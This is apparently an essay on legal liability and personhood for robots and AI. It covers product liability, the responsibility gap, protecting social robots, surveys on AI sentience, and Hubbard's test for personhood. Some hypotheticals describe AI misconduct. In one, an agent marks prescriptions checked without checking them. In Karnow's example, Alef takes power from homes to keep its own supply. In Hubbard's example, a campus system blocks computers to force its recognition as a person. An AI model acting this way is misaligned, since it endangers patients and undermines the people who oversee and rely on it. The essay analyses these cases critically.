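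In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on unpublished terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The two rulings came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and no appeals court reviewed either ruling. The case shows that a claim over a talking program can get past the objections that had protected software, at least before one judge, but not that a plaintiff would win.

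The European Union dealt with the same problem by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data, unless they used the data for professional purposes. Someone who loses family photographs because of a software defect may therefore have a claim, but Calo's author with the lost manuscript probably would not, if writing was the author's job.

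The directive keeps part of the older distinction. People who have lost only money cannot claim compensation under it, and under its preamble information is not a product, so the content of an e-book is not covered. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The chatbot is software but its advice is information, so European courts will have to decide whether bad advice is a defect in the software. There is a good argument that it is, because a chatbot generates its answer for the person asking instead of giving every reader the same text, as a publisher does.

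### Persuasion

Calo's distinction between informing and acting also assumed that a person decides how to act on the information. A driver who hears a warning, for example, decides whether to brake. The distinction seems less important if a machine can reliably get people to do what its operator wants.

Cofone worried about a device that seems to care for its owner's interests while serving somebody else's, for example by talking the owner into buying more than they want. Human salespeople do this too, but Cofone pointed out that people have ways of guarding against deception by other humans, though not yet by their own devices.

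A salesperson who talks customers into buying a thousand pounds' worth of unwanted goods has acted, not merely provided information. A program that did the same would have acted too, although the customers still chose to buy. Among humans, the law generally permits persuasion, punishes fraud, and imposes special duties on people such as doctors and lawyers whose clients have to trust them. These rules depend on what the speaker said and what the listener was entitled to expect, so they would work in much the same way whether or not the speaker had a body.

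### Behaviour that nobody specified

Emergence has held up better than embodiment. Ants are the usual example from nature, since each ant follows simple rules but the colony does complicated things. Calo explained that engineers want emergence because they can set a goal and let the machine find a way to reach it. Gillette reportedly fed a list of requirements into a program called the Creativity Machine and got a patentable toothbrush.

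Other writers called this quality autonomy, but Calo avoided the word because it suggests that the machine decides to act. He thought little was gained by "pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent". He made the same complaint about Chopra and White, who had proposed treating programs as if they had intentions. He wrote that this would only sometimes help the law reach a sensible result, and that they had no theory for telling when it would.

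Machine-learning researchers use the similar phrase "emergent abilities" for something else. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90% as models grow. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors in the digits are independent, its score rises from about 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap.

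That dispute has little bearing on Calo's point, which concerned how a finished machine behaves once it is in use. A model that gained all its abilities gradually could still surprise its owner, and an ability that appeared without warning during development might be completely familiar by the time the product went on sale.

Surprising behaviour causes problems for the law because many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or could have foreseen. Calo discusses a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon, and asks what would happen if it bought something illegal, such as Nazi memorabilia in France. He also mentions a Twitter account run for the comedian Stephen Colbert, which swapped the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews. One of its tweets appeared to accuse a presenter of vomiting up a communion wafer. If a person had written it, the presenter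 might have sued for defamation, but no person had chosen those words about him.

Proof is another difficulty. In 1863, an English court did not require a passer-by hit by a barrel from a warehouse window to prove what the owner had done wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows if people are careful. American courts generally apply this rule only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Calo imagined a patient injured in a hospital where several robots had taken part in diagnosis and treatment. The manufacturers, programmers and hospital might each have had some control, but perhaps none had enough for the rule to apply.

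### Karnow's air traffic controller

Curtis Karnow, a former federal prosecutor, had worked out this problem nearly twenty years earlier. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow 1996) describes an imaginary air traffic system called Alef, made up of many small programs in aircraft, control towers, satellites and weather stations. Aircraft manufacturers write some of the programs, pilots and controllers write others, and Alef writes more itself. Programs join and leave all the time, so Alef may send the same flight by different routes on different days.

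Alef solves new problems by comparing them with old ones, and sooner or later it picks a bad comparison. It might see an aircraft drop suddenly and conclude that it has a fuel problem, when the pilot was avoiding a collision. It might notice that collision warnings usually sound long before any danger, and start routing planes closer to obstacles. Or it might run short of memory and briefly lose contact with an aircraft at a critical moment. Engineers could forbid each of these behaviours once they knew about it, but they don't know in advance, and Karnow thought that enough prohibitions to make Alef safe would also make it useless.

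To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. Almost every event has countless causes, and courts use proximate cause to pick out the ones that should lead to liability, mainly by asking whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Karnow argued that nobody could have foreseen Alef's particular misjudgments, so courts would treat them like an unexpected storm and not hold the humans liable. Holding the software liable would be no better, because Alef has no money and the mixture of programs that caused the crash may not exist a minute later.

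The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. By Karnow's own account, the legal test is whether the defendant should have foreseen the type of harm, and anybody who builds an air traffic system can foresee that planes may collide. The exact chain of errors should not matter very much. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a later article on AI agents and negligence, makes this argument directly, rejecting the defence that a harm was unforeseeable because its causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. Karnow's argument is stronger for one of his stranger examples, in which Alef protects its own electricity supply by taking power from nearby homes. A developer might reasonably say that a blackout was not the kind of accident anyone expects from air traffic control.

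Karnow also called foreseeability "a moving target" that depends on what people generally believe technology can do. For example, courts once did not hold bars liable for drunken customers who drove away, or landlords for rapes on their premises, but some courts later did.

He designed his Turing Registry to avoid the question. It would sell insurance and put an encrypted certificate into each program, and hotels and airlines would accept only certified programs. If a certified program was in fact among the causes of a disaster, the Registry would pay, and nobody would have to show fault or work out which program had done what.

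Insurance works here because insurers need only averages and don't have to predict which program will fail. But the shared defect that concerned Zucca would also upset the Registry's calculations, since every program built on one model might fail in the same year. Karnow worried about programs coming from too many sources, and hardly expected that a few sources would supply so many of them.

In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), Karnow was no more optimistic about ordinary law than before. He concluded that negligence and strict liability were both probably inadequate for truly autonomous robots, though he thought the drones of the time were not autonomous in his sense.

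### The responsibility gap

The problem's usual name comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

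Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias described a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we would not blame the technician. Matthias then changed the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground which terrain is easy to cross. If this second vehicle falls into a hole, the operator has given no command, and the programmer can say that the vehicle acted on experience it gained after reaching Mars.

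In one of Matthias's more everyday cases, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a child. Matthias argued that in each case the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour and the owner did not choose it, so it would be unjust to blame either.

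He explained how programmers had lost control step by step. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. In an expert system, the programmer can still read the rules but no longer decides the order in which the program uses them. A neural network has no readable rules, only a mass of numbers, so people have to test it to find out what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error while it is working, so mistakes are unavoidable. Some programs even write other programs. By the end, the programmer has become a "creator of 'software organisms'".

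Language models fit parts of this account. They are neural networks, and nobody can tell what one will say by inspecting it. Researchers can now find and adjust some features inside them, as in the experiments on deception and role-play, so they are not quite the black boxes that Matthias described. Researchers are still far from being able to check a whole model for errors. However, developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so the model that misbehaves is the one they tested. It surprises people because it receives such varied requests. The developer therefore has less of an excuse than the programmer of the Mars vehicle, which kept learning on Mars.

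Matthias also treated moral responsibility and legal liability as one question, saying that he would not usually need to separate them. But the law often makes people pay without blaming them. A company may have to compensate someone for a defective kettle even though it took every reasonable care. The manufacturer of the robot dog could pay the child's medical bills on the same basis, without anyone having to say that the company had behaved badly. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. This concession matters more than he acknowledged, because a manufacturer does control the decision to sell a machine that will make unpredictable mistakes.

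The remaining gap in blame matters most in criminal law. A court should not send somebody to prison for a death they could not have foreseen. Calo suggested a new minor offence, committed when someone puts into use a machine capable of a specific harm and that harm then happens. This would express public disapproval, but it would also punish people for bad luck, because two owners could take the same risk and only the one whose machine caused harm would be punished.

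The European directive addresses machines that learn in its preamble, which states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity would make this excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though individual countries may remove this defence. In a dispute over a language model, lawyers would probably argue about whether an unpredictable error is an undiscoverable defect or an example of a well-known one.

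### Unpredictability without a mind

Balkin agreed with Calo that "emergence" was a better word than "autonomy", but thought complicated algorithms were only part of its cause. Modern systems have layers of hardware, operating systems and applications, which different companies constantly update. A bug that arises between layers may have no obvious author. Balkin replied "Code is lawless" to the law professor Lawrence Lessig's famous slogan "Code is law", which meant that software can control people as laws do.

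He also predicted that people would describe their machines opportunistically. They would call a machine only a tool to claim the copyright in a good novel it wrote, but say it acted unpredictably if it defamed somebody. Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares looks like an example of the second tactic.

Cofone thought the word "emergence" covered both unpredictability, which concerns what people can foresee about a machine, and agency, which he understood as the machine's own ability to respond to legal incentives. A rabid dog, for example, is hard to predict but can't be deterred by a fine. Cofone rated some familiar kinds of things on both scales so that courts could look for the closest match to a new machine.

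| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high |
| Child | High | High |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high |
| Domestic animal | Low | Low |
| Corporation | Very low | Low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low |

Cofone's example of unpredictability without agency is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after sixteen hours because it had begun praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. A person who said such things in Germany could be committing a crime. Cofone thought Microsoft might bear some responsibility, but less than if its employees had typed the messages.

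The split is useful, though some of the ratings are odd. A corporation responds to fines and taxes more readily than most children do, yet it scores lowest on agency, the same as a hammer. Cofone's comparison of driverless cars to domestic animals shows another weakness. He concludes that the manufacturer should be strictly liable, as a dog's owner is. But, as he says in a footnote, an owner is traditionally strictly liable only after the dog has shown that it is dangerous, often by biting somebody, though statutes in many states have removed this condition. The comparison therefore gives different answers in different states, and a lawmaker still has to decide which rule is better for cars.

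Language models have made the two scales harder to separate. An AI agent can read a statute, explain the penalty and change its plan, which looks like responding to the law. But it has no money to lose and does not fear prison, so it may be treating the statute's text like any other instruction. In that case, it would have a kind of agency that makes it useful to instruct but not to punish.

Balkin returned to the subject with his Yale colleague Ian Ayres in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many rules on speech, copyright and crime make liability depend on what somebody intended. Ayres and Balkin worried that if today's AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, a company could escape these rules by giving the work to a program. Suppose a newspaper publishes a false story about a senator. To win a libel case under American law, the senator has to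 prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a program wrote and published the story without any human reading it, there may be nobody who knew what it said.

Their solution is to use objective standards. Courts can compare what happened with how a reasonable person would have behaved, or treat somebody as having intended the natural results of an action, without establishing what anybody was thinking. A court would ask whether the newspaper took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the program. Ayres and Balkin insist that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are responsible, rather than the programs themselves, and call these people "the real parties in interest". This avoids the argument about machine minds and removes most of the practical reason for making an agent a legal person. But the rule about senators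 protects newspapers from paying damages for honest mistakes, and a standard of reasonable care would give a newspaper that used AI less protection than one that used reporters.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Phantom Agent*. They point to experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule. Calo had complained that Chopra and White offered no factors of this sort. Gervais and Nay apply theirs to recent litigation, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. They conclude that attributing an agent's conduct in this way serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without granting the machine any status.

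### When programs surprise one another

Most of these writers focused on a single machine that behaved unexpectedly. Karnow imagined many such machines, and Calo mentioned two real cases in which programs had responded unpredictably to one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered. In 2011, competing algorithms on Amazon raised the price of a book to $23.6 million.

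Simple rules can produce a price like that. Suppose one seller's program charges 30% more than its rival, and the rival's program charges 1% less than the first seller. Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, but together they raise the price by almost 29% each round, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds.

This only partly fits Calo's sense of emergence, since nobody specified the result but it wasn't useful to anyone. It fits Cofone's idea of unpredictability better. It also creates a problem for anyone who tests AI agents one at a time. A developer could find no fault in an agent tested alone and honestly report that it is safe, but the same agent might behave very differently among other agents.

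Suppose a hospital's agent must check every prescription against the patient's allergies. It exchanges messages with a pharmacy's agent that has started marking prescriptions as checked without checking them. The hospital's agent begins to do the same, and a patient dies. Nobody at the hospital told its agent to skip the checks, the developer had tested it carefully, and the pharmacy's agent never handled this patient's prescription. This is close to the tangle of causes that Karnow described, and no one had the exclusive control that Calo discussed.

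A court could still decide the case by asking, as Ayres and Balkin would, whether the hospital was reasonable to connect its agent to outsiders without checking a sample of its work. The hospital might reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular misunderstanding. Calo thought the law might need a test other than foreseeability when useful systems surprise everyone involved, and might rely more on managing risk, as environmental and financial regulation does. A rule requiring hospitals to check samples would manage risk in this way, and it would apply even if nobody had predicted how the agents would fail.

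## Experiments and surveys: how people treat machines

Calo's idea of social valence suggests another way for a machine to gain legal protection. If people respond to robots as living agents, the law might protect robots because of those responses. This argument avoids the question of consciousness that Solum left to a jury. It depends instead on how people respond to robots, which psychologists can test.

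### Between person and object

Calo cites a 1944 experiment in which people attributed social roles even to simple moving shapes. Robots can provoke much stronger reactions. In Iraq, a soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot. American law often compensates people who get hurt rescuing another person, but not those who get hurt rescuing their possessions. A New York court refused compensation to someone who had rescued a cat from a roof. Courts can treat a risk taken for an object as one person's eccentricity. Calo asks whether they can keep doing so once people form deep and predictable attachments to machines.

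He also expected people to blame machines. In research at Stanford, people who used a robot to do a task gave it more of the blame for failure and more of the credit for success if it looked human. Calo imagined the maker of a surgical robot asking hospitals not to give it a name or a gender, so that an injured patient would be less likely to blame the robot and sue its maker. He concluded that the law would have to make room for a new kind of legal subject, "halfway between person and object".

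Balkin liked the word "halfway" but thought the position would be unstable. He described a substitution effect, in which people let a machine stand in for a human or an animal for certain purposes and stop when it suits them. A substitute teacher takes the class but probably doesn't get the regular teacher's pension. A soldier may mourn a bomb-disposal robot as a comrade, while the government sends robots into battle because their destruction won't turn voters against the war.

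Judges and legislators can make such substitutions on purpose. Copyright law, for example, treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates at work, and a court could apply this rule to a picture made by AI without believing that the program is an employee. On this view, judges and legislators decide how to treat a machine one rule at a time, and the machine has no single halfway status. This resembles the bundle theory of personhood, although Balkin was describing how people behave, not what a legal person is.

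### Darling's comparison with animals

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the best-known proposal for protecting robots, first in 2012 and then in a book chapter in 2016. It concerned social robots, which companies design to engage people's feelings. Examples are Paro, a robotic seal for nursing homes, and Pleo, a toy dinosaur. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) argued that laws against animal cruelty follow human sympathy more closely than biology. Many Americans oppose killing horses for meat but eat cows, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale songs. If sympathy moves legislators, they might one day protect robots too.

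People feel some sympathy for machines. Darling describes an American military test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg with each explosion. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane.

But horses, cows and whales can all suffer. Sympathy may explain why the law protects some of them better than others, but it doesn't follow that sympathy alone would justify protecting something that feels nothing. Darling expected this objection and borrowed an argument from Immanuel Kant, that people who are cruel to animals become cruel people. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because the child might kick a cat next. A law against robot cruelty could then be justified because it prevented harm to cats and children.

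This second argument requires evidence that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to animals or people. Calo points to the known link between abusing animals and abusing people. The link is strong enough that in some places officers who answer a report of animal abuse must call child welfare services if children live in the house. However, the link may exist because violent people hurt whoever is nearby. A ban on kicking robots would protect animals or people only if kicking robots made the kickers more violent, and nobody had shown that it did.

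Zuckerman (2013), in *kate darling on robot ethics*, reports two objections from the audience at a talk by Darling. The first was that we do not worry about people who torture stuffed animals. Darling, citing the psychologist Sherry Turkle, replied that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots. A child decides when a doll is sad, whereas a robot that demands attention can draw a response that the child didn't choose. The second objection, from Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center, was that the law generally forbids conduct because of its consequences, not because of what it reveals about someone's character.

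Darling herself pointed out that it would be hard to say which machines the law covered. She suggested defining a covered machine as "an embodied object with a certain degree of autonomous behavior" designed to interact socially with humans. This would leave out the landmine robot, which nobody had designed to be likeable. The law would also restrict what people could do with their own property, and might discourage companies from developing such robots.

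Even if a legislature accepted the proposal, the robot would not become a legal person or hold rights in Stone's sense. It would have the same status as a farmer's chickens, which the farmer owns but may not mistreat.

### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, tested how children would judge the mistreatment of a robot. Ninety children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands, showed them an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball and requested a hug, which 94% gave. An experimenter then interrupted a guessing game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that being put in the closet didn't matter to it. Robovie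 said that this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

The researchers then interviewed each child for fifty minutes.

| Child's view | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Robovie can be a friend | 77% |
| Robovie has feelings | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 54% |
| Robovie should receive pay for its work | 42% |
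| Robovie should have a vote in presidential elections | 33% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 14% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 11% |

Nearly all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there. Under a stricter test, which required a moral reason and the belief that the act would be wrong even in a country where it was normal, 31% objected on Robovie's behalf and 74% on a person's. The 15-year-olds were the most sceptical, with only 37% objecting at all to putting Robovie in the closet.

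Most of the children thus wanted some protection for Robovie but accepted that people could own it, much as with a pet. The answers about ownership are hard to interpret, because "Can a person own Robovie?" sounds like a factual question, and a child might reasonably have assumed that the laboratory owned it. The researchers also asked about aliens who arrive on an Earth with robots but no people, and 63% of the children said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie. Either the children had understood the earlier question differently, or they allowed humans to do things they would not allow aliens to do.

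The psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people who socialise with robots are only playing along, as an audience does with the characters in a play. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children had kept to their views throughout a long interview. They also cite a later experiment in which a researcher asked children directly whether they had to pretend. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about the robot dinosaur Pleo.

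The children may have been sincere, but they were mistaken about Robovie. Hidden operators controlled it, and the researchers had scripted its protests. When the interviewer suggested that a person at a computer was controlling it, 81% of the children disagreed. The experiment also had no group that watched Robovie go into the closet quietly, so it can't show how much of the sympathy the pleading caused.

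### A toy called Frank

Adults also hesitate to harm robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* describes Darling's workshop, where participants were very reluctant to destroy toy robots. One man finally struck a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent. But people might hesitate because others are watching or because the toy looks expensive, so the workshop is weak evidence of sympathy.

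Darling, Nandy and Breazeal ran a more careful version in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015). They asked 101 adults to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that moves like an insect, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved for some participants and stayed still for others. Some read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had escaped from the building and behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The researchers timed how long each person waited before striking.

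People waited 3.5 seconds on average if they had read nothing, 5.4 seconds if they had read about Frank and 6.1 seconds if they had read about the unnamed object, so evidently a story could make people wait longer without naming the toy. People waited about five seconds on average whether or not they had seen the toy moving. The stories had the largest effect when the toy had stayed still, raising the average wait from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

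People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the rest. This is the best evidence that the pause was related to sympathy, since compassionate people have no obvious reason to worry more about the price of a toy. Still, each of the six groups had only 16 to 18 people, and the overall effect of each story barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger effect for still toys came from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the results. A delay of a few seconds is also weak support for a law, especially when most people who pause go on to strike the toy.

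### Attachment without a body

In that experiment, a few sentences of text had more effect than lifelike movement. This fits Balkin's view better than Calo's. Calo had tied social valence to physical robots that move, but Balkin thought AI systems might seem alive because they speak. He noted that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement.

Chatbots have since shown that people respond socially even to machines without bodies. In 2022 a Google engineer came to believe that a language model had subjective experience. Sewell Setzer talked with Character.AI's invented characters for months, entirely on a screen. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

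That protest doesn't show how many users thought GPT-4o was conscious, because the people who complained were not a random sample and some may simply have preferred its style. People often become attached to a machine without believing it has a mind. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 3,000 messages in online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Members wrote about AIBO as a technology in 75% of the messages and as a social being in 59%, but as having moral standing in only 12%.

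Surveys about AI in general give different impressions depending on the question. The Sentience Institute surveyed 3,500 Americans between 2021 and 2023. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), 20% believed that existing AI systems were sentient. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked for probabilities instead, in a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

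| Date | Median probability that an AI has subjective experience: public | Median probability: AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The two surveys are compatible. The public's average answer for 2024 was 16%, well above the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. Both surveys predate the models of late 2026, so they don't measure what people think of those models.

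If lawmakers wanted to extend Darling's proposal to chatbots, they would have to delete "embodied" from her definition. Almost any friendly chatbot might then qualify, and it is hard to say whether insulting it, deleting a conversation or ceasing to pay for it would count as cruelty. Withdrawing a model also raises a problem that discontinuing a robot dog does not. The dog's owner can still keep it, but the user of a model that runs on the company's computers has nothing to keep.

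### Which rights people would grant

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans, recruited online, about eleven possible rights for future machines. The average response was against every right except protection against cruel treatment, the one closest to Darling's proposal. Responses did not differ significantly between questions about robots and questions about AI programs, which is more evidence that a body matters less than Calo thought.

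The participants were most opposed to a right to life and a right to hold assets. Yet many lawyers would find the right to hold assets the most useful, since a machine with its own money could pay for harm it caused. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, strong majorities of both groups said that AI systems with subjective experience should be accountable for their actions. These were different people answering different questions, but together the results suggest that the public sees property as a privilege and has not considered how a machine without any would compensate a victim.

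Lima and colleagues also tested whether participants would change their minds. Each participant read a few cards, which took about a minute and a half on average, and then answered the questions about rights again. Cards about companies and a New Zealand river, which are already legal persons, moved the average answer by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Cards about women, slaves and children, who lacked rights in the past, moved it by only 0.13. This counts against Stone's argument from history, at least as a way to persuade people quickly. About 17% of those who had been opposed overall became supportive.

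The participants' opinions were not very firm, since they shifted after ninety seconds of reading. Lima and colleagues concede that the cards somewhat favoured rights, so some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group read neutral cards. A smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to represent the American population, produced a similar ordering of the rights.

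In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about an AI that can feel pleasure or pain, and about eight other groups, including companies, animals and people who will live in the far future. Only about a third of the participants supported legal personhood or standing (the ability to bring a lawsuit) for the AI, so most people's reluctance to give machines these rights does not come only from doubt that machines can feel.

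The Sentience Institute found similar support, with 38% in favour of legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% wanted to ban its development. The two views are compatible, because anyone who thinks a sentient machine would have rights has a good reason not to build one. Dreksler and colleagues, using different wording, found no majority for a ban. Their participants supported protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience about as much as that of businesses, and much less than that of animals.

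### Should the law correct these responses?

A critic could say that pity for a toy insect is a mistake, and that the law should help people get over it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has a similar worry about systems that only seem conscious. The Robovie experiment supports the critic, because somebody wrote the robot's line about being afraid of the dark. A company could write similar lines for a chatbot to discourage customers from cancelling. If the law protected whatever people felt sorry for, the company could get its product protected by having it plead with users. Balkin warned that when we deal with a robot we are also dealing with the people who deploy it, even if we don't realise it.

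The mistake may be hard to correct. Over half of the children thought Robovie had been treated wrongly, even though they had heard the experimenter say it was just a robot. People can also become attached to a machine without making the mistake. Many AIBO owners knew they had bought a machine and were fond of it anyway, and someone who grieves for a withdrawn chatbot may know that it felt nothing.

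In those cases, the law could protect the person by requiring a company to give notice before it withdraws a companion, or by forbidding designs that fake distress to keep people paying. Calo asked how courts should compensate someone for losing a machine whose emotional value the market can't replace. These measures would treat the human as the injured party, so they wouldn't require a halfway status for the machine.

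Kahn and colleagues saw a harder problem for designers, and admitted they had no easy answer to it. If a robot does whatever a child demands, the child may get used to ordering around something that acts like a person. If the robot objects, as Robovie did, it claims a moral standing that, in their view, current robots do not have.

People have also often made the opposite mistake, failing to sympathise with beings that could suffer, such as whales before anybody recorded their songs. Common assumptions about the mind could mislead people in either direction. Most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but most AI researchers disagreed. Somebody who holds the public's view and reads a good novel by an AI will probably conclude that the AI is conscious, although the novel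 may only show that the assumption was wrong.

Public attitudes are therefore poor evidence of what a machine is owed, but they may help predict what legislators will do. Even for that purpose, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) advises caution in extrapolating from current surveys. Sympathy has not reliably led to legal personhood either. Companies became legal persons without it, and dogs and horses are still property in most legal systems even though people love them.

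## Theories of personhood: who would qualify, and the case against

A principle might be a better guide than sympathy to who should be a legal person. Some legal theorists have tried to say what traits a machine would need for owning it to be unjust. Others think personhood comes in parts, and that a machine might hold a few of them for convenience. Critics reply that neither approach gives a good reason to make a machine a person.

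### Hubbard's test

Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, proposed the most detailed test in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011). He imagined a university computer system that tells everybody on campus it is now a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and blocks the desktop computers until the university agrees.

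Hubbard started from the reason liberal societies give for letting people own themselves. Human beings can generally reason, think of themselves as selves and plan their lives, and animals cannot do so to the same degree. People who denied self-ownership to a machine with these capacities would contradict their own reason for claiming it. Hubbard concluded that such a machine has a right not to be property unless there is a very good independent reason to deny it that right. He left open whether it could also vote or marry.

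His test has three conditions, and he judges all of them by behaviour. First, the machine must be able to interact with its surroundings, learn from experience, and think and communicate at the level of an ordinary adult. It doesn't need a body. An AI agent built on a language model meets most of this condition, since it can hold a conversation, make plans and use tools. Whether it learns from experience is less clear, because developers usually stop adjusting a model before they release it. But an agent can keep notes and consult them later, and a man with amnesia who relies on a diary in the same way is still a person.

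Hubbard also requires a machine to have a sense of being the same self over time and a plan for its life that it cares about. A thermostat has a goal but doesn't care whether it reaches it. The machine must care about its survival and about some purpose beyond survival, which can be strange. Hubbard borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who solves mathematical problems for a living and whose pleasure is counting blades of grass. A machine with that pleasure would qualify, and it would not need to feel rage, jealousy or deep sorrow.

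An AI agent usually has no plan of this kind, only a goal from a user that lasts until the task is done. But the user could write a paragraph telling the agent that it dreads being switched off and has always wanted to catalogue the world's lichens, and the agent might behave accordingly for weeks. If behaviour is all that counts, the user has created a person by writing that paragraph. Hubbard could answer that the behaviour must be stable over a long period, but a user can leave the paragraph in place indefinitely. To avoid this result, he would have to ask where the plan came from, and he chose a behavioural test partly to avoid questions about what lies behind the behaviour.

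Hubbard's last condition is that the machine can live in a community with other persons. He asks only for what Rawls called a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side respects because it gains by doing so. The machine must understand what people want and why, but it needn't care about them. Hubbard sets this low standard partly because states deal with one another this way. He also thinks that a machine, like a child, might develop a sense of justice only after people have begun to treat it as a person.

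Today's agents understand people well enough to bargain with them, but a truce holds because each side has something to lose. An agent with no property and no stable desire to continue existing has nothing to lose, so it fails this condition for much the same reason it fails the condition about caring.

Hubbard expected critics to say that the machine only simulates a self. He replied that nobody denies that people in aeroplanes are flying, although aeroplanes do not fly like birds. Like Solum's defence of imitation, the comparison works for reasoning but not for caring about something.

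Hubbard also considered the company that spent millions building the machine. Parents don't own their children, but they know they are raising a person, whereas the company expected a return. He suggested that the machine could owe its production cost as a debt, and the company would bear whatever the machine could not reasonably repay. He was more concerned that machines might displace humans as the dominant species, and thought this danger might justify limiting their rights. Yet he warned that machines with no wish to dominate might develop one by resisting human control.

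A corporation fails Hubbard's test, as he acknowledges, because it has no feelings or self-consciousness, and its owners can buy, sell or dissolve it. Since corporations are already legal persons, the test identifies which things nobody should own, not which things can be legal persons.

### How the boundary has moved

Hubbard wanted a test that would show where the boundary of personhood lies, while James Boyle, a law professor at Duke, has paid more attention to how people drew it. His *Endowed by Their Creator?* (2011), published by Brookings, discusses an imagined AI called Hal alongside laboratory animals with human cells. It opens with a Stanford scientist who was considering creating mice with brains made entirely of human cells. Researchers would watch the mice and kill any that developed a human brain structure, even though that structure might give a mouse a claim to protection.

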